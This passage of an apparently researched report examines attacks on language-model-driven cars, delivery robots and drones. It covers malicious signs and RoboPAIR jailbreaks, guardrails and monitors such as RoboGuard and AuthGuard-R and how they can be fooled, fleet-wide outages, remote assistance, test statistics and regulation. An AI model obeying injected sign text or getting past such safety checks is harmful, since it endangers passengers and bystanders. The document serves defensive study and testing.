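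When the simulator supplied perfect information about the scene, the success rate rose further, to 90.3%. Perception errors were therefore still a large problem, even though nobody was trying to deceive the car.

### RoboGuard

A robot can do harm without hitting anything, for instance by blocking an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a check called RoboGuard that covers such dangers.

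An engineer gives RoboGuard some general rules and a description of what the robot can do. The researchers used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot works, its mapping software sends RoboGuard a list of nearby places and objects and how they connect. An LLM, which the researchers call the "root of trust", works out what each rule means in that setting. This LLM never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot put text directly into its prompt.

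The LLM writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. Suppose there is a person in region 2 and a user has told the robot to run into them. The LLM might write:

G ¬goto(region_2)

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. RoboGuard joins all such constraints into one formula:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every constraint. Ordinary software checks the plan step by step and accepts it if it satisfies φ. Otherwise, it discards the plan and requires the robot to follow φ instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the constraints. The proof cannot show that the constraints are the right ones, because an LLM wrote them.

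The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, including knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded each task in ten ways and tried each version in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful request until the robot's planner accepts it. The table shows the share of trials in which an attack made the robot carry out an unsafe plan.

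| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |
| Real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. The third result is especially useful because the attacker could adapt to the defence. Many of the defences for navigation models were not tested against such an attacker. The test on the real robot used only 35 harmful requests, so its result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

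For street machines, the main gap is that every attack came through the user's instructions, which the root-of-trust LLM does not receive. It does receive a description of the scene, which could include a sign. If the mapping software copied the sign's words or accepted a false label, the attacker could influence the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate model of its surroundings and that a badly compromised model would cause safety failures.

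### Hazards that no rule names

RoboGuard did much worse in tests that another team designed around different dangers. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found that it authorised 39% of unsafe commands in a written benchmark and 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. One kind of task was dangerous because information was missing. For example, a robot might have to bring someone a bottle from the fridge without knowing what was in it.

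SafeGate uses an LLM to list a command's possible hazards and matches them to safety conditions that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or refer it to a person. If a hazard matches none of the conditions, SafeGate refers the command to a person.

SafeGate authorised none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, judging the same commands without SafeGate's structure, also authorised none of the unsafe ones but only 51.8% of the safe ones. Obi and colleagues created both SafeGate and the benchmark, so SafeGate's advantage over RoboGuard might be smaller in tests by other researchers. A delivery robot waiting on a pavement can refer a command to a person more easily than a car in moving traffic can.

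A robot can also work out new rules from the scene around it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system in which a vision-language model interprets camera images and identifies areas the robot should avoid. For instance, a line of traffic cones can mark a closed area even if the robot could fit between them. A separate controller then keeps the robot out of that area.

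In simulation, a check that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe movements in tasks like this, while CORE handled 93.3% of them correctly. On a real four-legged robot, CORE's success rate was 86.6%. But the vision-language model took about four seconds per image. In that time, a pavement robot at 6 km/h travels about 7 m and a car at 50 km/h travels 57 m.

### When the sign deceives the check too

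CORE can recognise a closure only by interpreting the scene, so a misleading scene might affect it too. The researchers did not test it with malicious signs.

The danger of shared perception is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a sign deceives the planner in 80% of trials, and the check misses 5% of bad plans. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds in

0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

of trials. But if the check uses the same VLM to interpret the same image, it might miss almost every plan that the sign has corrupted. The attack would then succeed nearly 80% of the time, even if the check had worked well on ordinary mistakes.

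*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a VLM that labels a planned trajectory safe or unsafe, with a calibration step that limits the probability of missing an unsafe one. Such statistical guarantees normally assume that new scenes resemble those used for calibration. An attacker who designs a sign to deceive the VLM breaks that assumption, so the guarantee may no longer hold.

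Checking whether a model's actions match its stated reasons also isn't enough. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's path with its written reasoning. It reports that false alarms are common and that some unsafe paths match the reasoning. In the CHAI tests, GPT-4o wrote that a sign suggested it was safe to move forward, then chose to proceed. Such a monitor could have approved that decision because the explanation and the action agreed.

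A better check uses data that the attacker can't easily change. For example, a printed sign doesn't alter the distance that lidar measures to a van. An attacker could still defeat the check with false lidar data, either by inserting it into the robot's internal messages or by firing timed laser pulses at the sensor, but both take more skill than putting up a sign.

Checking for obstacles with lidar cannot make up for a warning that the vision-language model fails to give, though. If an attacker stopped the model from recognising the burning vehicle in Waymo's example, the lidar check would give the car no reason to turn around.

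### Checking the route

Distance checks also miss wrong turns, because a car can turn the wrong way without coming close to anything. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that methods such as RSS are not designed to detect a misinterpreted direction. The paper tests a monitor that checks for conflicts over direction as a car approaches a junction.

The simplest route check compares the planned path with a map of permitted areas. A delivery robot's software could reject any path from the language model that goes onto a motorway or along a railway line. This limits the worst outcomes, but the robot could still go to any wrong address inside the permitted area.

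A stricter check compares the proposed route with the shortest one that conventional navigation software can find. Let L be the length of the shortest route at the start of the trip, x the distance already travelled, and r the shortest remaining distance after the proposed turn. The check accepts the turn if

x + r ≤ (1 + k)L

Here k is the extra distance the operator allows, as a fraction of L. If L is 2 km and k is 0.2, the whole trip can be up to 2.4 km long. Suppose that after 1 km a malicious sign makes the model propose a right turn that would leave 1.3 km to go. The total would be 2.3 km, so the check would accept the turn. If a second sign then made the model propose a turn that raised the total to 2.6 km, the check would reject it.

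The software has to keep the original value of L. If it calculated a new limit after every turn, an attacker could lead the robot far away through a series of small detours. The operator also has to choose k carefully, because a low value blocks genuine detours around roadworks and a high one lets an attacker divert the robot further. Even a detour within the limit could take the robot to a thief waiting in a quiet alley.

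This check needs a known destination, so it would not suit a drone searching for a missing hiker. The check would also need adapting for a system like VELMA, which follows descriptions of turns and landmarks instead of driving to an address. *AutoAgent0* includes a guard for route consistency, but no one seems to have published a test of route checks against malicious signs or adversarial suffixes.

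### A safe route to the wrong address

If an attacker changes the destination before the trip starts, the shortest route leads to the attacker's address and will pass the route check. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice claims that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone, so a check for physical safety would not stop it.

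The system adds a second check, which compares each proposed action with a mission that the operator has signed digitally. The mission lists the permitted destination, objects and areas, along with other limits. The software also records where each piece of information came from, so that text from the camera can describe a closed door but not change the destination. The robot acts only if both checks approve.

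Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials in which injected text tried to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The second check rejected all 109. In a smaller test, the safety check alone accepted all 11 unauthorised actions that the researchers had written. The two checks together rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions.

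The perfect score is less surprising than it looks because the check mostly compares entries in a proposed action with entries in the signed mission, and the test software labelled the source of each entry correctly. No robot moved in these trials. On a real robot, the difficult part would be turning the model's plan and the camera's observations into correct entries.

The check also depends on what people include in the mission. In an early trial, it wrongly allowed a robot to return to base because the mission did not include the condition that the robot could return only when its battery was low. After the researchers added that condition, the check rejected the same action.

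If Station 101 really is closed, the robot has to wait until the operator signs a new mission.

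## Safe stops, remote staff and faults across a fleet

An automated vehicle needs a fallback for when it has no acceptable path or loses contact with its operator. The usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable state (usually a stop) that the vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Several American companies told US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that their cars typically reach this state by pulling off to the side of the road, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

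One stopped car is usually only a nuisance. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, many cars stopped on the same evening and blocked roads across the city.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a live lane relies on the drivers behind it to avoid a crash. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 69 m to stop. If a lorry hides the stopped car until the driver is 50 m away, the driver will hit it at about 58 km/h.

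A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train, which cannot swerve and takes far longer to stop than a road vehicle. Software can't prevent every breakdown like the delivery robot's in Miami, but it can keep a vehicle from entering a crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

A car stopped outside a fire station may be in no danger, and its sensors may detect nothing wrong, so it needs a map that marks the station's exit as a place to keep clear. A drone needs a landing place within reach throughout the flight.

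These cases also complicate the rule that a machine should stop when a stranger asks it to. Unless something is in its path, a car could respond by stopping at the next safe place. If it stopped immediately, an attacker with a sign could choose where it stops.

### The confirmation backlog in San Francisco

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a surge in these requests slowed the staff during the power cut of December 20, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

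Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars is probably a count of stops rather than cars. According to the filing, only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo said that just over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on. That leaves about 63, which fits the city's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo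 adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports that view, since the cars handled dark traffic signals until the staff fell behind. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS pointed out, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request concerns only one car and goes to whoever is free.

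Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks across the whole region, so the company needs to control who can do it.

### The unexplained halt in Wuhan

Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said the fault affected at least 100 cars, Reuters (2026) reported. The police received no reports of injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars, according to Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

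The public still doesn't know the cause. The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", which covers many possible faults. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that customer service told a passenger who pressed the car's SOS button that there was a network fault. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that analysts suggested either a cloud communication problem or a software flaw.

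凤凰网's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped them where they were. Later that month, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. In September, FintecDaily found that Baidu had still not explained the fault or its fixes.

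A lost connection is the most plausible explanation because it fits the passenger's account and the simultaneous stops. But Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so the fault may have stopped only about a tenth of them. Either the fault did not reach the whole fleet or most of the cars were off the road. There is no public evidence that an attacker or a language model was involved.

If the cars did lose their connection, their response was poor. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to 凤凰网, and traffic police had to rescue them. A car that could drive itself to the roadside without the cloud would have avoided much of this.

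After the failure, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported. Licensing resumed in July, and some customers in Wuhan's suburbs could order cars again in August. In late November, Baidu was still running road tests there to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

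### What remote staff can do

Most American robotaxi companies say their remote staff advise the car rather than drive it. The table is based on letters that the robotaxi companies and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path | Only by prompting a stopped car to leave a lane on a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h); unused outside training |
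| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, unlock doors, restart systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), as a last resort |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal limits | No |

Giving remote staff more control helps in some emergencies but makes a stolen account more dangerous. Tesla's staff could move a stranded car off a crossing without waiting for someone to reach it. An intruder with the same access might be able to change a passenger's destination and unlock the doors. Tesla's letter describes several protections, including a hardware login device, encrypted connections and a rule that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary.

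The companies all say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this, citing the Waymo car that passed a school bus. A car can more easily reject a path that would hit something than a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve on its own.

All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how many staff a fleet needs on a normal day, let alone during a blackout.

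### When requests outnumber staff

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This is usually enough because most cars need no help at any given moment, and Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. In the blackout, however, cars that requested confirmation at a dark signal waited for a person to answer.

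Suppose a company has 70 staff, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. A blackout then affects 800 cars, and each one asks for confirmation after every three minutes of driving. If every request got immediate attention, each car would send one every 3.5 minutes, and the staff would receive

800 / 3.5 ≈ 229 requests a minute

They can't keep up, so a queue forms. It eventually stops growing because a waiting car does not send new requests. From then on, each car gets an answer once every

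800 / 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes

In each 5.7-minute cycle, a car drives for three minutes and stands still for 2.7, long enough to count as a stoppage under California's two-minute definition. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars are standing still.

The company could fix this in three ways. It could double the staff to 140, who could answer 280 requests a minute. It could have the cars send requests half as often, which would cut the demand to about 123 a minute. Or it could withdraw 310 cars, since 70 staff can just about support 490. It would also need some spare capacity, because requests arrive in bursts.

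The senator's report emphasizes latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote staff. Waymo's median one-way latency for staff in the Philippines is 250 milliseconds. The car's wait in this example is more than 600 times as long, so the number of staff matters far more than their location.

An attacker would struggle to create such a queue with posters. If ten cars an hour passed each poster and every car requested help, it would take 840 posters to occupy all 70 staff. A small company with two people on duty would be much easier to overwhelm. False map data that reached every car at once could overwhelm either company.

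### Valid orders that block a street

Attackers can also jam a street by ordering many vehicles to the same place, without interfering with how any of them drives. On September 1, 2022, someone placed bulk orders through the Russian ride-hailing service Yandex Taxi, and human drivers followed them to the same part of Moscow. Yandex said that several dozen drivers received the orders and that the jam lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time*. Holroyd (2022), in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*, put the number of drivers in the hundreds.

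In July 2025 Riley Walz, a software engineer, played a prank on Waymo in which fifty people gathered on a dead-end street in San Francisco, ordered a car each and did not get in. Waymo charged each of them $5 for the missed ride, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025), so the prank cost about $250. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) reported that Waymo responded by disabling rides until the next morning. Bedigan (2025) says the shutdown was limited to the immediate area.

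Each of the 50 orders came from a real customer and named a place that Waymo served. Digital signatures would not have helped, and neither would a check that compared each car's route with its destination. The problem was the total. A street stays passable only if

n + m ≤ C

Here n is the number of vehicles already on the street, m is the number on their way, and C is the number the street can hold while leaving room for other traffic. A single order contains neither n nor m, so only software that tracks the whole fleet can apply the limit, and it would still miss vehicles from other companies.

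A malicious map listing could cause the same jam without any false customers. If language-model assistants in many cars relied on it, they could all choose the same address, and each trip would look normal.

### Limiting a fault to part of the fleet

A cap on vehicles per area would have stopped most of the cars in Walz's prank from setting out. The cap should depend on the street, because a dead end can hold fewer cars than an avenue. A cap would also turn away genuine customers after a concert, or people trying to leave a neighbourhood during a fire, so staff need a way to raise it. A second cap could depend on how busy the remote staff are. According to its letter, Zoox already monitors this and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

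Staged updates limit how many machines receive a faulty model at once. The company installs the new version on a few cars, waits, then extends it to the rest. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 days of driving by one car. If 30 cars run the new version for a week, the chance that the fault will appear is 19%. With 300 cars, the chance is 88%. In a fleet of 3,000, the fault would appear about three times a day.

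A staged update could still fail to reveal a backdoor, since the trigger might never occur during the trial. Staging also delays urgent security fixes, so a company may have to accept a higher risk of faults to fix a known vulnerability quickly.

The operator also needs an alarm that goes off when many machines make the same odd choice. Suppose each of 800 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unplanned stop in any minute. If the stops were independent, ten or more in one minute would happen by chance less than once a century. Real stops cluster around crashes and big events, so a usable alarm threshold would have to be higher than ten. The alarm should also cover choices that seem reasonable for one vehicle. In August 2026, several driverless delivery vehicles in Shenzhen blocked a one-way road by queuing behind a broken-down bus, while other drivers reversed or went round it. According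 to the operator's account in *多辆自动物流车“趴窝”堵路* (翁, 2026), staff eventually steered the vehicles past the bus.

The most useful alarm for malicious signs would go off when several cars leave their planned routes at the same spot. Three cars in a row at one junction would justify having someone check the camera images.

Staff need a way to withdraw a faulty model once they find it. If the model only advises, as Waymo's VLM does, the company might be able to switch it off and keep the cars running on their other components, though they would handle unusual scenes less well. A car that gets its whole path from one model would need an earlier version stored on board, and should change versions only when parked. The earlier version may contain security flaws that the newer one fixed. An attacker could use the withdrawal command to disable the fleet, so it should require approval from two people.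 The command also needs a working connection, which the cars in Wuhan may not have had.

When other methods fail, someone on the spot has to move the machine. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the city's hearing in March that the company relied too much on emergency crews to do this, SFCTA reported. But a blocked crew can't wait for a tow truck. A pavement robot could have a brake release so anyone could push it aside. A car could have a control that lets a responder drive it a short distance at walking pace without a remote assistant's approval. The control should work when the mobile network is down, perhaps with a physical key carried on fire engines and ambulances. Someone will eventually steal or copy such a key, so the car itself should enforce the speed and distance limits.

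## Tests and legal duties before deployment

Before a company uses a language model to steer a machine in public streets, it should test whether strangers can misdirect the machine. The law rarely requires this test directly. As of December 2026, several large markets require manufacturers to protect a car's electronics from attackers, but none of their vehicle rules seems to mention printed signs that mislead a car without anyone hacking it.

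### What a convincing test needs

Suppose a company reports that a malicious sign changed its car's decision in 10% of trials. That figure means little unless the company also reports how often the car made the same decision with no sign and with a harmless sign of the same size.

Testers should also evaluate the car while it drives, not only on photographs. A simulator can run thousands of drives cheaply, but testers then need enough outdoor trials on a real vehicle to check that the simulator's rates are realistic.

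Testers should test the exact model that the company will install, including any smaller copy made to fit on the vehicle, and repeat at least part of the test after each update. Those playing the attacker should know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. The tests should also include real closure notices and roadworkers' boards, because a car that ignored all writing would pass every test that used only malicious signs.

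### The rule of three

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. A single success would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

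Suppose a small fleet passes 5,000 ordinary signs a day, and the company wants to know how often its cars will mistake one for an instruction.

| Trials without a mistake | Highest plausible rate | Mistakes per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 5.5 million | 0.00005% | About one a year |

Nobody could run the last of these tests with real signs on a track, so the company would need simulation, recorded driving and an independent check that makes most mistakes harmless.

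The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials of one sign usually aren't. Suppose testers show the car 30 signs, ten times each. If the results for each sign have a correlation of ρ, the 300 trials are worth only about

300 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.9, that is 33 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9%.

A low average success rate for malicious signs is not enough to show that a system is safe, because attackers choose which signs to use. Suppose 1% of the signs an attacker might print would work. An attacker who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then put it up at a busy junction. Testers should therefore also report how many attempts a skilled team needed to find its first working sign.

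### Vehicle cybersecurity: UN Regulation 155

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 1, 2026.

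A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get a vehicle type approved, it must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. An approval authority then checks the documents and tests a vehicle.

It is debatable whether this covers a printed sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sign leaves the components working normally. An annex lists dozens of threats that every manufacturer must consider, and three entries come close:

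- The vehicle accepts information from an untrusted source. This entry concerns communication channels, and the listed remedy is to verify each message, which a car can't do with a poster.
- Someone interferes with short-range wireless systems or sensors.
- Someone manipulates the information that a sensor collects. The example is a magnet held against a sensor on the gearbox.

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another suitable protection when the listed one isn't sufficient. An authority could reasonably use these clauses to ask about malicious signs. But its own tests focus on the risks the manufacturer rated as high, so it might not test for malicious signs if the manufacturer left them out of its assessment.

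Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, to meet the regulation. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers who follow it list what an attacker could damage, work out how, and rate each attack by its harm and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. An attack that uses a poster needs little access or equipment, so it should get a high feasibility rating if the engineers identify it.

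ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour by a system that has no fault, such as a car that mistakes an advertisement for a traffic light, but it leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Different teams could therefore be responsible for the same wrong turn, depending on whether a sign misled the car by accident or was designed to do so.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different agreements.

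Global Technical Regulation 26 is meant for countries such as the United States and China, which must still put it into national law. In January the United States said it intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. UN News predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the new rules would take effect in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to the regulation. It will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

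Both versions rely on a safety case more than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. That duty isn't limited to electronics, so a safety case might have to cover malicious signs. The weakness is that the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an assessor has to notice what it leaves out.

Guidance on the rules may narrow what companies report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would make any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable. The proposal would also delete an entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel, and that entry might have fitted a sign attack better.

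### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that closely fits a malicious sign. The article also covers tampering with training data, and so includes backdoors.

However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act lists vehicle approval laws separately, in Section B of Annex I. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI in products covered by those laws, and Article 15 isn't among them.

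The AI Act can still affect cars through vehicle law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes technical rules for automated vehicles. This binds the Commission rather than the carmaker. The Commission amended its rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and could amend them again to require tests with malicious signs.

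Even this route covers only AI that counts as a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, a system intended only for assistance or convenience has no safety function. A voice assistant that sets destinations might therefore not be covered, although the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

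### Britain, the United States and China

To be authorised as self-driving under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must travel safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car that strangers could easily direct through a red light would struggle to meet that standard, even if nobody had altered its software. The Act leaves the detail to later regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

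The United States does not require ordinary vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. A company needs an exemption only if its vehicle does not meet a standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel, and exemptions have long been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. A Waymo car with ordinary controls needs no exemption, so regulators would not examine how it responds to signs through this process.

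Federal law is stronger after deployment, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate any safety defect and order a recall. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. A defect doesn't have to involve hacking, so if a car followed instructions on posters, NHTSA could also treat that as a defect, but only once it knew about the problem.

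The agency also seems to be working on broader expectations. A paper it submitted to a UN group in October lists possible chapters on emergency responders, roadworks and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The list does not include a chapter on cybersecurity.

California requires companies to get a permit before operating driverless cars. For years, its permit rules have also required them to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false vehicle control commands. A malicious sign is arguably a false command, but there seems to be no industry standard for resisting such signs, so the certification probably doesn't cover them.

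China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it focuses on a vehicle's communications, software and data. A separate mandatory standard will set detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves in some or most conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that by late June the drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval.

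### Machines that fall between the rules

UN Regulation 155 covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles, so it normally doesn't apply to pavement robots. The EU classes these robots as machinery. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved machinery to the same list as cars, so pavement robots, like cars, are exempt from the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028.

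The machinery rules may protect people from malicious signs better than the vehicle rules do. From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The wording does not limit how the attacker reaches the system. After several published experiments with misleading signs, a manufacturer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

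Rules for pavement robots in the United States offer less protection. State laws usually limit the robots' weight and speed, and cities add permit requirements. NHTSA has long held that unusual-looking vehicles that can't exceed 20 mph are not motor vehicles, so federal safety standards don't cover them. If that view applies to DoorDash's Dot, which has a top speed of 20 mph, the robot can use public roads without meeting those standards.

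Public-safety drones are often exempt from the rules for other drones. The EU's main aviation law excludes aircraft doing police, firefighting or search and rescue work for a public authority, unless a country chooses to include them. The 2026 amendments tell the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes aviation rules, but this has no effect on police drones that those rules don't cover. In the United States, a police force can fly its drones as "public aircraft" and take responsibility for their airworthiness itself, though few forces have staff who could test a vision-language model.

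Regulation 155 leaves a gap when a carmaker buys a general-purpose model from another company. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under the regulation, and they must identify the risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to them. The carmaker would have to do this by contract, and a small carmaker may have little power to make a large AI company agree.

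The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test them against attackers, but only for large-scale "systemic" risks, which are unlikely to include an attack using a poster at one junction.

### Who must report an attack

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would a malicious sign count? |
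|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturer to approval authority | At least once a year | If the manufacturer regards it as a cyber-attack |
| US crash-reporting order, 2025 version | Manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to NHTSA | Five days for the most serious crashes | Only if there was a crash |
| US defect law | Manufacturer to NHTSA | Five working days after it identifies a safety defect | If the manufacturer accepts that the weakness is a defect |
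| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most other connected products, probably including pavement robots, to cybersecurity authorities | 24 hours for a first warning | Possibly, if the sign exploited a weakness in the product |

The last of these duties began on September 11, 2026. It doesn't cover cars, so a robot maker in the EU may have to report an attack within a day, while a carmaker could wait for its annual report. The AI Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents, normally 15 days, doesn't apply to cars either.

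If a fake sign sent a car to the wrong street and the car hit nothing, the incident would probably not appear in any prompt public report. California has partly addressed this since July 2026 by letting police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so an illegal turn would at least leave a record.

A company can report an attack only if it recognises one. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep data for analysing attempted attacks, but doesn't explicitly require this to include camera images and the model's output. Britain's 2024 Act also provides for official inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They could look for a malicious sign even if the company had not suspected one.

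### Who is liable

The person who puts up the sign may be committing a crime, though perhaps not hacking. Computer crime laws generally depend on unauthorised access or damage to a computer, and it is unsettled whether showing words to a camera counts as either. Older traffic laws may fit better. California bans any unofficial sign in view of a highway if it attempts to direct traffic, and English law makes it an offence to deliberately put something on or over a road when doing so is obviously dangerous.

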